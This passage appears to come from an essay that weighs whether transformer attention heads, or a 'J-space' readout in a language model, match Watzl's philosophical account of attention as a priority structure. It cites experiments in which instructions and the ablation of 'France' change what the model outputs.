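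But each ranking covers only one head at one position. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a text of 100 tokens involves 14,400 rankings, and no component combines them into one. The heads also rank places to read from, whereas Watzl's priority structure orders states and activities. And the top item in a priority structure should have more influence than the others, but the position a head ranks highest is often an attention sink, which contributes almost nothing.

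Human attention also relies on a limited, short-lived memory, whereas a transformer head can read any earlier position. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model therefore has less need to keep important content active from one moment to the next.

Watzl treats attending as something a person does, so no single mechanism in the brain would count as attention on his account either. A fairer question is whether the model as a whole has anything like a priority structure, and the J-space is a better candidate for that than any attention head. Its contents have more influence than their size would suggest, and they respond to instructions. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in the readout. Telling the model that a topic was irrelevant kept the topic out of the J-space more effectively than forbidding the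 model to think about it.

The likeness is incomplete because the J-space has separate contents at each token position, although neighbouring positions often share them. More importantly, the J-space resembles only the structure, not the activity of regulating it. Attention heads could do much of that regulating, and the J-space would then be partly a product of attention's organising rather than an alternative to it.

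One experiment suggests that the contents of the J-space help organise processing. The model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, and was then asked to name a different country. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space made the model name France about five times as often, though it could still name France when asked which country the sentence described. The model apparently uses the early representation to keep the word out of its answer. That representation may change where later heads attend, as happens in GPT-2 small, but the experiment did not test which components suppress the word.
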